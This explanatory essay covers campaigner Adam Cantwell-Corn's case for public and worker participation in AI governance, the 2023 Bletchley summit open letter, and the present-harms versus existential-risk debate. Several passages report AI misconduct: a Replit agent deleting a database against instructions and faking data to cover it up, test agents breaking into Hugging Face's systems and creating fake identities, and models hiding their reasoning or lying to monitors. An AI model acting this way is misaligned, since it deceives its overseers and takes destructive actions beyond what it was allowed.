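# Adam Cantwell-Corn on public participation and affected communities' voice in AI governance

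## Who Adam Cantwell-Corn is and why he says AI must be governed collectively

Adam Cantwell-Corn is a British campaigner who leads policy on technology and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 47 British unions with over 5 million members. He argues that workers, the general public and affected communities should help decide how companies build AI systems, who buys them and what rules they must meet. Affected communities are groups of people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it, such as tenants rejected by a landlord's screening software.

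### From a local magazine to the TUC

Cantwell-Corn came to AI from local journalism. In 2014 he and Alon Aviram started the Bristol Cable, a news magazine and website owned by its members. Its first front page carried an investigation into the exploitation of hospitality workers, when he was himself working long hours in hospitality. When he left, he wrote in The Bristol Cable's *A goodbye for now from Adam, a Cable co-founder* (2022) that the paper had its origins in community organising and that almost 2,800 members backed it. Each member holds an equal share and one vote, whatever they pay, according to Power to Change's *The Bristol Cable*, but members do not vote on what the Cable publishes. Even at annual meetings, the staff mostly wanted "a temperature check or a steer" rather than a ballot, Cantwell-Corn told the Membership Guide, a handbook for newsrooms. In AI policy as in newsrooms,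 people use the word "participation" for both a vote and a steer, although a vote gives participants much more power.

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Cantwell-Corn joined Connected by Data, a small campaign on data and AI. In *Adam's leaving blog* (May 2026), he describes a programme with trade unions that took him to working men's clubs at the Port Talbot steelworks and picket lines at Amazon's Coventry warehouse. He also helped to build a network for civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, rights groups and unions). The network's best-known act was an open letter against the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which was mainly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). By August 2025 he was also the TUC's policy lead, the title beside his name on *Building a pro-worker AI innovation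 strategy*. In May 2026 he left Connected by Data to do the TUC job full time.

He now takes part in some official discussions of AI. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists him as a member of the panel, which advises ministers and officials on responsible AI and first met on 2 March 2026. He also represents the TUC on the Mayor of London's AI and Jobs Taskforce, as the TUC's *Workers and Machines* newsletter reported that spring.

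### What Connected by Data campaigns for

Jeni Tennison, a former head of the Open Data Institute who also chairs the government panel, founded Connected by Data in March 2022. It campaigns for communities "to have a powerful say in decisions about data and AI" (Connected by Data, *Data and AI are changing our world*). Tennison limited it to five years at most. In March 2026 it confirmed that it would close in 2027 (Connected by Data, 2026), but in August Macaulay (2026, *Weeknotes*) reported that staff were still discussing whether a "regeneration" might follow.

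The campaign wants participatory governance, meaning arrangements that give affected people a part in decisions, from consultation to shared control. One kind is a deliberative process, such as a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The workplace equivalent is worker voice, the influence that workers have on decisions, directly or through unions. Unions exercise it mainly through collective bargaining, in which they negotiate pay and conditions with an employer on behalf of a group of workers. Those conditions may include algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor, pay or discipline workers.

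Tennison's original reasons, set out in *Connected by data* (2022), were about data. She pointed out that in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, one person completing a Facebook quiz exposed the data of friends and relatives who had not taken it. Other people's film preferences also influence what Netflix recommends to you. She argued that we need to make decisions about our data collectively, because companies process it that way. She added that the harms fall most heavily on people who are already marginalised. Years of asking individuals to manage their own data had failed, she said, because the processing is complex, people often have no real choice of service, and companies design the choices to suit themselves.

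### The argument of the 2023 weeknotes

Cantwell-Corn took up this reasoning in his weeknotes, the short work diaries that Connected by Data's staff publish. His entry from February 2023, written three weeks into the job, opens with a line he credits to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze: "Machines are social before being technical". He says he is no student of Deleuze, but he takes from the line a set of questions that people could have asked about mechanised looms and can ask about decision-making software: who owns the machine, what it is for, whom it affects and whether those people have a say.

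By itself, this only shifts the focus from how well a system works to what it does among people. His case for collective governance depends on the next claim, that because organisations use data in aggregate and its impact is societal, "its governance must be collective too".

In another of the early weeknotes, Cantwell-Corn also writes about "decision subjects", people affected by an automated decision even if none of their own data went into it. Data protection law gives rights mainly to data subjects, the people the data describes. If a council closed a bus route based on software analysis of satellite images and traffic sensor data, the passengers would be decision subjects but would have no use of their personal data to object to.

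The weeknotes draw on the organisation's earlier work for the claim that individual consent and individual rights miss much of the harm. The clearest example is in Connected by Data's written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into AI governance. The evidence is dated November 2022, before Cantwell-Corn joined, so it records the organisation's position and is not his writing. In that example, a person who asks for an insurance quote sees one price. If the insurer's software charges some ethnic groups more, only a comparison across all customers reveals it, so a right to complain is of little use to a customer who sees a single quote.

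This part of the argument is strong. My friend cannot consent for me, and some harms are visible only in statistics, so individual rights are not enough. That doesn't make them useless, and Tennison herself leaves some room for personal choice.

In his *Weeknotes* of August 2023, Cantwell-Corn also argues that socially useful technology will not be a by-product of the "chaotic market" and that who gets to shape it is a political question. He had been talking to parents and education workers about the software spreading in classrooms, and they seemed to have little control over it and to have given little meaningful consent. He notes that schools follow a tightly controlled curriculum and safety rules for play equipment, yet vendors were selling them potentially transformative software without guidance, input from those affected or evidence for its intended effects. In focus groups he was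 helping to run with Wales TUC, workers were unsure how AI was affecting them and even why their employers had introduced it. Meanwhile, he argues, developers were warning of human extinction while using the population as a testbed. By December he was describing these issues as age-old tensions about power, progress, burdens and benefits, and who sets the terms of the debate.

The examples are first-hand but, as one would expect of a work diary, short on detail. He gives no numbers and names no school or employer. The examples also don't quite support his conclusion. State schools are public bodies spending public money, so when parents have no say in what they buy, public purchasing has failed at least as much as the market. Workers who don't know why their employer introduced a system first need an explanation, and a legal duty to inform them would provide one without giving them any share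 in the decision.

### Does a collective effect justify a direct say?

"Collective governance" can mean that society makes binding rules for everybody, as elected governments ordinarily do, or that the people affected by a system take part in decisions about it. The argument from aggregation supports the first well enough, but it does not obviously support the second, and the campaigners' own comparisons show why. Tennison likens data to food, where regulation saves each of us from having to check our meals for plastic. Cantwell-Corn makes a similar comparison with play equipment. In both cases, officials and technical experts can write the standards, and few people feel wronged because they had no part in writing them.

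The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes this objection to the whole movement for wider participation in AI governance. He argues that the call for participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in a way that leads to injustices, creates moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Resources have also been a problem for Connected by Data. Tennison wrote in 2026 that its civil society network had almost 150 members in its messaging group but that she was struggling to get others to lead or even administer it. If professionals in the field are hard to recruit for this work, parents and warehouse staff are unlikely to be easier.

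A more direct argument for participation starts from legitimacy. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that decisions affecting the public should include input from those they affect, so citizens must have a right to deliberate on how AI systems use data and what they aim at. Democratic theorists call this the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion available but immediately saw problems with it. Neighbours may have different stakes in schools and in zoning, so each decision would need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. And since American policy has profound consequences abroad, a friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in American elections. The philosopher Robert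 Goodin accepts this last implication and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his version is the only coherent one, but that it cannot serve the principle's original purpose of determining who should decide what.

The concept of a decision subject makes this difficulty worse because it removes the only simple test of who is involved, which is whether the system holds their data. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users affects almost everybody, and giving everybody a say would look much like an election.

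The principle fits Cantwell-Corn's own examples better, because a school has a known set of pupils, parents and teachers, and a workplace has a payroll. Fung and Gray mention parent–teacher associations as a working example of giving people influence because they are more affected than their neighbours, and they count union representation as a form of influence alongside the vote. So the principle supports his argument reasonably well for classrooms and warehouses, but much less for the design of a frontier model.

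His texts also suggest two replies to the objection that elected government is enough, although he does not present them as replies. Both appear in the leaving post, in his description of his work as building "countervailing sources of insight, policy ideas and political power".

One argument for collective governance is that people who work with a system learn things about it that officials and executives do not know. Cantwell-Corn calls his visits to workplaces a powerful check on abstraction. The TUC makes a commercial case for the same point in an early 2026 issue of *Workers and Machines*, which cites a Microsoft report according to which centring workers' voice in AI design raises productivity and satisfaction. These are good reasons to consult workers but weaker reasons to give them power, since a ministry or an employer could collect the same knowledge through interviews, and employers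 already have a motive to do so if it raises productivity.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, identify the general problem with such arguments: if people should have a say because it improves results, that justification fails wherever another method gets better results. They prefer to justify giving people a say as a way of treating them as equals and not dominating them. They partly rely on a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the division did, although 80% of them changed nothing. Being heard may have mattered in itself, but Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may simply have found out that the division was already good.

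The argument from power is the better answer to Himmelreich. Cantwell-Corn describes organised workers as a "countervailing force" to employers, big technology companies and policymakers. If government itself needs a counterweight, pointing to government does not answer the argument. Nor does the argument depend on aggregation, because an employee dismissed by software using only her own data still faces a stronger opponent alone. But it leaves open whom the counterweight should be accountable to. Unions have members who join, pay dues and vote, but pupils and patients have no union, and many charities that speak for affected communities have no comparable mandate.

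In its evidence to Parliament, Connected by Data went further than the 2023 weeknotes in proposing what should be done. It asked for "a right of participation" in the development and governance of AI for the people and communities affected by it, along with recognition of collective impacts and stronger enforcement. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors, such as Ofgem in energy, and an independent body reporting to Parliament would oversee the public sector, so the proposals would not bypass elected government. The organisation identified who is affected case by case, which is probably the only way to do it. For recruitment software, it suggested consulting the public on general rules, and then consulting employees and prospective applicants on the rules inside each organisation.

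In its details, though, the right mostly entitles people to be consulted, to see and appeal decisions, and to have organisations complain on their behalf. Developers would have to publish assessments showing whether they had consulted affected people and addressed their concerns. Tennison had complained in her launch post that participative approaches "lack teeth", because an organisation can hold a citizens' jury and ignore the result. Under the 2022 proposals, an employer could still ignore the result but would have to do so publicly.

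## The open letter against the 2023 AI Safety Summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the TUC and Open Rights Group, a British campaign for digital rights, coordinated the letter. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24*, the campaign had already held a private discussion with other civil society groups to find common ground on AI safety.

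The signatories had not seen the guest list. On 27 October, Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reported that people were still guessing who would attend and that a freedom of information request had been delayed. The UK government added the names to its web page *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) on 31 October, a day after the letter.

The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation; Amnesty International; Privacy International; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council. The largest was the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million members, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. Its leaders can claim to speak for those members, though few of them can have had a view on the Bletchley Park summit.

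The signatories of the letter, which the TUC published in full, complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They called the summit a closed-door event, preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They said people already suffer harm from AI, such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. They demanded that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work after it.

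Cantwell-Corn's own comments were sharper than the letter, which said that tech companies were seeking to shape the rules. The press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quoted him describing the letter as a challenge to "the unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests". He also said that AI policymaking needed a rethink, at home and abroad, to steer the technology in a democratic and socially useful direction. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* attributed "narrow interests" to the letter, but the phrase is his. The headline's claim about domination by Big Tech also came from the organisers, not the letter.

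The campaign claimed that the government had shut out affected people and that companies were shaping rules in which they had a stake. Either accusation could be true without the other. For example, a meeting of only ministers and professors would exclude warehouse workers without giving Google influence over the rules.

### Who was at Bletchley Park

The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has more organisations from academia and civil society (46) than from industry (40). However, about half of the 46 are universities, national academies or their research centres, and the list contains no trade union and no organisation of patients, tenants or benefit claimants. It does include two signatories of the letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry.

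The government had said it wanted a small, focused discussion among about 100 people, and offered everyone else other ways to contribute. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted a round table with civil society groups, and the public could put questions to officials on X and LinkedIn. The government also arranged four preparatory events with partner organisations. The partners included techUK, the technology industry's trade association, but no union or consumer group.

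Some of the invited critics then published a statement of their own. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations were behind it, but the text, in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*, lists seven organisations and five individuals as signatories. They asked governments to enforce existing laws and to require independent testing of AI systems rather than rely on companies to assess their own. They mentioned discrimination, automated decisions on welfare benefits and software that influences workers' pay.

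So the substance of the open letter did reach the summit, through people who study these harms professionally. If a wider guest list was meant to inform ministers, its absence mattered less than the campaign suggested. But these attendees wrote that only a small subset of civil society had been invited and that they could not adequately represent the diverse communities affected. The accusation is correct about workers, since no union was there. If unions are meant to be a counterweight to employers and technology companies, as Cantwell-Corn argues, a researcher who knows about algorithmic management can't fill that role.

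### Why the government invited the developers

The government wanted the summit to agree on safety measures that individual organisations should take, and it warned that even the people building new models sometimes could not predict what they would be able to do. Such measures would be hard to settle without companies like OpenAI taking part. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) argues more generally that rules are unlikely to be effective without the support of technology companies' leaders, but that their influence also hinders work on more immediate risks such as election disinformation. Ciaran Martin defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* by comparing AI with the internet, whose designers never had such a conversation about security. He wrote that we suffer daily cyber attacks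 as a result.

Sunak also shared one of the critics' worries. In a speech on 26 October, he noted that only the organisations developing the technology were testing its safety. His remedy was to build expertise inside government, starting with a £100 million taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

These are good reasons to invite the companies, but they don't justify giving them a privileged say in the agenda. The preparations suggest they may have had one. Sunak's two representatives began the formal engagement in early September by talking to other countries and leading AI developers, while Donelan met civil society separately. The programme for the second day included a small group of governments, companies and experts but did not mention civil society.

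The government thought bias, misinformation and mass automation were best handled by other international bodies and its own domestic work on regulation. But the domestic work was not producing rules, which weakened the case for this division. Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and in November the House of Commons science and technology committee criticised the lack of AI regulation in the King's Speech, the government's programme of new laws.

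Critics alleged regulatory capture, in which companies steer the policies meant to control them towards their own interests. Scientific American noted that the summit's term "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the AI Now Institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, the institute's director, Amba Kak, went further and spoke of "complete industry capture" of the conversation. The shared term is weak evidence of capture. The summit also produced little for companies to steer: a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union, and a model-testing plan that, according to Digital Watch, ten companies joined.

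The government provided better evidence for Cantwell-Corn's broader complaint about AI policy. Its notes to the King's Speech described a data protection bill as "co-designed with industry, for industry". Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* quoted the line in its round-up after the summit. The bill covered automated decisions, so it would have affected people who had no part in designing it.

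Critics of industry influence did not have to doubt extreme risks either. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and attended the summit, also said beforehand that powerful technology companies were capturing the agenda. Leahy was concerned enough about dangerous AI to help start a campaign called Control AI.

### What an equal seat would have meant

The signatories did not say how many places they wanted, who should fill them or whether "equal" meant equal to companies or to governments. If they meant an equal number of places, the government had promised something close to that. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives, said the places would be split roughly between ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). An even split of 100 places would have given civil society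 about 25, but it could still have left out every union because the government chose the guests.

Nothing in the letter suggests that the signatories wanted equality with governments, which would have been a much larger demand. Only governments signed the declaration, so an equal seat would have meant letting unions and charities negotiate an international text alongside elected ministers.

Equality with the companies is the more plausible reading. It would have required the government to include unions and community groups in the September talks, while it was still settling the agenda, and in the closed sessions on the second day. These groups would also have needed a way to choose their own representatives. The union federations could have done this quickly because they already elect leaders. People whom a lender's software has turned down have no similar organization, and the letter includes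 no method for finding someone to speak for them.

The signatories justified the demand by saying that including these voices would give the public and policymakers "the full picture". That is a reason to listen to people, which a good survey or round table might achieve. Cantwell-Corn's talk of domination implies that people need a share of power, which the letter never spells out. This vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, since a union federation, a browser maker and a human rights group can all want to take part without agreeing on what they would do.

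### The network behind the campaign

In his leaving post, Cantwell-Corn counts the letter among the achievements of the Data and AI Civil Society Network, which Connected by Data convenes. The 2023 press releases credit only the three coordinating organisations. The network was much smaller then, with over 40 organisations according to Connected by Data's report for 2023–24, compared with almost 150 members in 2026. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* names Big Brother Watch, the consumer group Which?, the children's charity NSPCC and the Church of England among the network's participants.

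Cantwell-Corn describes the network as a forum rather than a formal coalition, which he says would have excluded too many participants. Members swap tips and gossip, draft joint amendments to bills and promote one another's research. Such a forum cannot commit the Church of England to a position. An open letter suits it well because each organisation decides for itself whether to sign, but the drawback is that signatories don't have to do anything afterwards.

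He admits that bringing such disparate groups together "is a real challenge" and that the organisers learnt as much as they succeeded. In Connected by Data (2026), Tennison blames part of the difficulty on funding, because charities compete for the same grants and so have a reason to play down each other's work.

The network has had more tangible success in Parliament than at Bletchley Park. Its members campaigned against the data protection bill, which lapsed when the 2024 general election was called. Connected by Data credits the opposition with getting the bill dropped. The election mattered at least as much, because bills that have not passed by then normally fall, but steady opposition can influence which ones ministers push through in the last few days.

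### Press coverage and later summits

The organisers tallied media appearances from 30 October to 6 November. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023) lists 39 digital items, two news agencies and eight broadcast entries, from the BBC's evening news to Vanessa Feltz's show on Talk TV. It describes the digital items as "mostly" referring to the letter and press release. The list includes the Scientific American article, which is about the attendees' statement and does not discuss the letter. Even with some padding, this is a lot of coverage for a small campaign. In *The UK AI Summit*, Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and AI critic, called the letter a landmark moment.

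Connected by Data later claimed that the letter had forced politicians to address the role of workers and civil society. In 2026, Cantwell-Corn claimed more modestly that, with the help of the broadcasters, it "helped to pull AI's societal harms into the frame". This is believable as a statement about that week's news, but the timing makes it doubtful as an explanation of what governments did. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged bias and threats to privacy, but governments signed it only two days after the letter appeared, and Politico was already analysing leaked drafts on 26 October. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that attended the summit, told PoliticsHome that the government had already widened the agenda in response to feedback over the summer. Some of that feedback, which predated the letter, may have come from the same campaigners.

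The letter did not visibly widen the invitations to the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. The participants' list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine academic and civil society bodies and 18 from industry. It again includes no union, and Connected by Data is not on it. The categories are loose, since the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi counted as academia or civil society in 2023 and as a company in 2024, but moving it back would still leave industry with more places. Seoul was a smaller meeting, but the share of places for civil society and academia also fell. Afterwards, campaigners were still asking for wider participation by workers and the public.

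The agenda did change at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the French organisers made the future of work one of five themes, alongside public service AI, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. This time Connected by Data took part, co-hosting an official side event on civil society's place in AI governance and a separate symposium on participation, for which more than 800 people registered in person or online. Its 2023 panel of randomly chosen citizens was also cited in a planning webinar for the summit, which is more direct evidence of its influence than any from the letter.

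But France had its own reasons for the new agenda. President Macron was promoting €109 billion of private investment in data centres and AI projects, and he joined other leaders in complaining about red tape. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that the meeting replaced earlier caution with boosterism. Britain, whose government the campaigners had written to, refused to sign the Paris declaration. Soon afterwards it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Computer Weekly reported, removed bias and freedom of expression from the institute's work.

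Connected by Data again helped to run a symposium on participation alongside the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26*. One of the symposium's speakers, Ashwin Upreti, then wrote an article with the Indian MP Sasmit Patra, arguing that society bears AI's risks and must have a say in governing it. Cantwell-Corn does not mention any of the three later summits in his leaving post. By then he was focusing on unions and public purchasing, and Connected by Data had concluded in its 2024–25 report that the big decisions about AI were out of its control, but that smaller ones in schools, hospitals and workplaces were still open to influence.

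## Present harms, existential risk and what counts as AI safety

The signatories of the 2023 open letter objected to the summit's agenda as well as its guest list. They said the agenda focused too much on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems", meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They contrasted these with harms "felt in the here and now", including dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the squeezing of artists and small businesses by a handful of technology companies.

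They argued that present harms should be dealt with first, which they wrote would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they did not deny that future risks exist. The press release, published under Cantwell-Corn's name, was blunter. Its summary accused the government of focusing on speculative risks "instead of" present ones, and Abby Burke of Open Rights Group complained in it about "future, apocalyptic risks". Cantwell-Corn's own quoted comments are about who makes policy and do not mention extreme risks. He had earlier complained that developers warned of extinction while using the public as a testbed, which is a charge of hypocrisy and does not rule out that the warnings are right.

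The claim about foundations has some academic support. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse, so present harms and existential risk overlap. It is a position paper and does not estimate the size of the effect.

The claim is more convincing about institutions than about technology. A regulator that investigates lending software needs inspectors, legal powers and experience getting documents from reluctant companies, and it could use all of these to investigate frontier AI developers. But its work on lending software would not teach it how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning from the people testing it.

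### What Cantwell-Corn has said since

In the TUC's 2025 report on a pro-worker AI strategy, Cantwell-Corn wrote that people should be critical of hype but recognise that today's AI technologies are "the least capable they will ever be". He concluded that the government had a duty to anticipate and manage change. He noted that some leading AI companies openly aim to build machines that outperform humans at most tasks, but he thought a rapid collapse in employment was unlikely.

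Cantwell-Corn's report is about work, and he treats even alarming behaviour by AI as a matter of skills. He describes how an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of tasks by itself) from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's entire database against explicit instructions, then created fake data in an apparent attempt to cover up the error. He uses the incident to argue that employers must keep staff who know enough to catch such failures. A safety researcher would see it as a small example of a system slipping out of its operator's control, which is also a reasonable reading.

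He also proposed that workers and unions inform the research of the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. This is a modest request, because it covers only research on workers and economic disruption and would give unions no part in the institute's tests for dangerous capabilities.

In July 2026 Cantwell-Corn told MPs that "we are in a position of radical uncertainty", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He accepted that AI may be transformative, or already is, but perhaps more slowly than some chief executives suggest. He proposed a "no-regrets framework", in which policymakers and unions plan for every eventuality and meanwhile do what would be good anyway, such as raising Britain's low investment in skills.

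This is sensible advice about jobs, since training is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. It is less useful for extreme risks, because many of the precautions have serious downsides if the danger never arrives. Halting work on a new model, for example, would forfeit real benefits if the model would have been harmless. Such a measure is more like fire insurance, which people buy even though they will probably never claim on it. Planning for every eventuality would include such precautions, but he was talking about the economy.

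Cantwell-Corn does not say in the TUC report or in his evidence to MPs whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or whether companies should pause its development. The MPs didn't ask him about these ideas because their inquiry was about business and the workforce, so his silence is not evidence that he dismisses them.

### The case for acting before the harm appears

A "remote" risk can be far off or improbable, but neither is enough to decide what should come first. A distant danger needs attention now if the remedy takes decades to develop, and an improbable one may need it if nobody could undo the damage.

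Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways AI might cause extinction, one of which is accident or misuse, above all help with biological or chemical weapons. They cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

The other is an AI system that pursues goals of its own. Designers struggle to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents people from changing its instructions. A system much more capable than its operators might therefore succeed in resisting correction. Regulators usually learn from a bad product or a plane crash, but in that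 case they would have no opportunity to learn from the mistake.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, is named for the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The chance of an AI disaster may not be tiny, either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

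Such figures are guesses, and the signatories had reason to call the subject speculative. Policymakers can justify almost any expense by guessing at enormous harms, whereas a worker sacked because of faulty software is an identifiable person with a known remedy. But the uncertainty is a reason to find out more, and that requires specialists such as biologists and security experts, who can test whether a model could help to make a weapon. A union representative is unlikely to do this better.

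A summit may also reasonably have a narrow remit. Parliament can restrict dismissal by algorithm without other countries' agreement, but it needs their cooperation to protect Britain from a dangerous model built abroad. This defence would be stronger if the government had been passing domestic rules to deal with other harms.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics go further than the letter and claim that talk of extinction diverts attention and resources from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument around four claimed effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that does not yet exist.

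They find the argument poorly supported. Investment in generative AI did rise sharply, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics and civil society figures with no financial stake. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so the paper is not neutral, though it is fair to ask for evidence of cause and effect.

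Hoes and Gilardi supplied some evidence from three online survey experiments, which they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes on measures such as likelihood and seriousness.

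The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the third and largest experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

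One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, this drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the third experiment did not reproduce it. However, only the second experiment included British participants, who made up half of its 3,000, while the third was entirely American. The failure to reproduce the drop is therefore weaker evidence about Britain, whose government the letter addressed.

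Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals think after reading a few headlines. Their participants rated each harm separately and could call all of them serious, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the safety side, therefore goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is right that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

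The evidence on government agendas is more mixed. Three of the four round tables on risk at Bletchley Park were about frontier dangers, and one was about society. But the declaration covered both catastrophic harm and matters such as fairness and privacy. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) found few firm commitments of any kind in it. On the day the letter appeared, President Biden issued an executive order that dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as security.

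Extinction risk did not come to dominate politics afterwards either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it would not rule out catastrophe. In the United States, the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

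The best British example of existential risk displacing attention to present harms is the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's work. But ministers were turning towards crime and national security, which are also present concerns. A general reluctance to regulate business explains the lack of protection for workers better than fear of extinction does, and that reluctance also left frontier AI without binding rules.

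Some people worried about extinction have the opposite fear, that popular causes will crowd out theirs. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht warns that a broad movement against AI might drop existential risk altogether. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that the movement will lose to the industry unless it allies with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) partly support McCoy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action and that concern rises when campaigners talk about harms closer to home. If they are right, people worried about extinction have more to gain from an alliance than campaigners like Cantwell-Corn do.

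### How "remote" reads in late 2026

Three years after the letter, its use of "remote" is harder to defend. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that during testing, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

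In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, but neither company's reply contradicted the substance of the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

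Six days later the British government adopted much of this concern. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He relied partly on a letter from the AI Security Institute. In a passage that Burnham read to MPs, quoted in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute said that AI's capabilities could outpace "the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained highly uncertain. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

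This evidence shows that loss of control is a practical problem for people working with today's models, so "speculation" no longer describes it, though the evidence doesn't show that extinction is likely. The signatories were writing about the systems of 2023, when their judgement was easier to defend. Cantwell-Corn's remark to MPs about a longer timescale is more recent, but it concerned AI's effect on the economy, which can change slowly even when laboratories make rapid progress.

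The distinction between present and future harm has also become less clear. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, suggested that the attackers had used AI, though the investigation was not finished. He told Byrne that the national cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Benefit claimants are among the people campaigners usually have in mind when they speak of present harms, and because they depend on the department's systems, protection from what frontier models can do already matters to their daily lives.

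### Where the camps agree and where they differ

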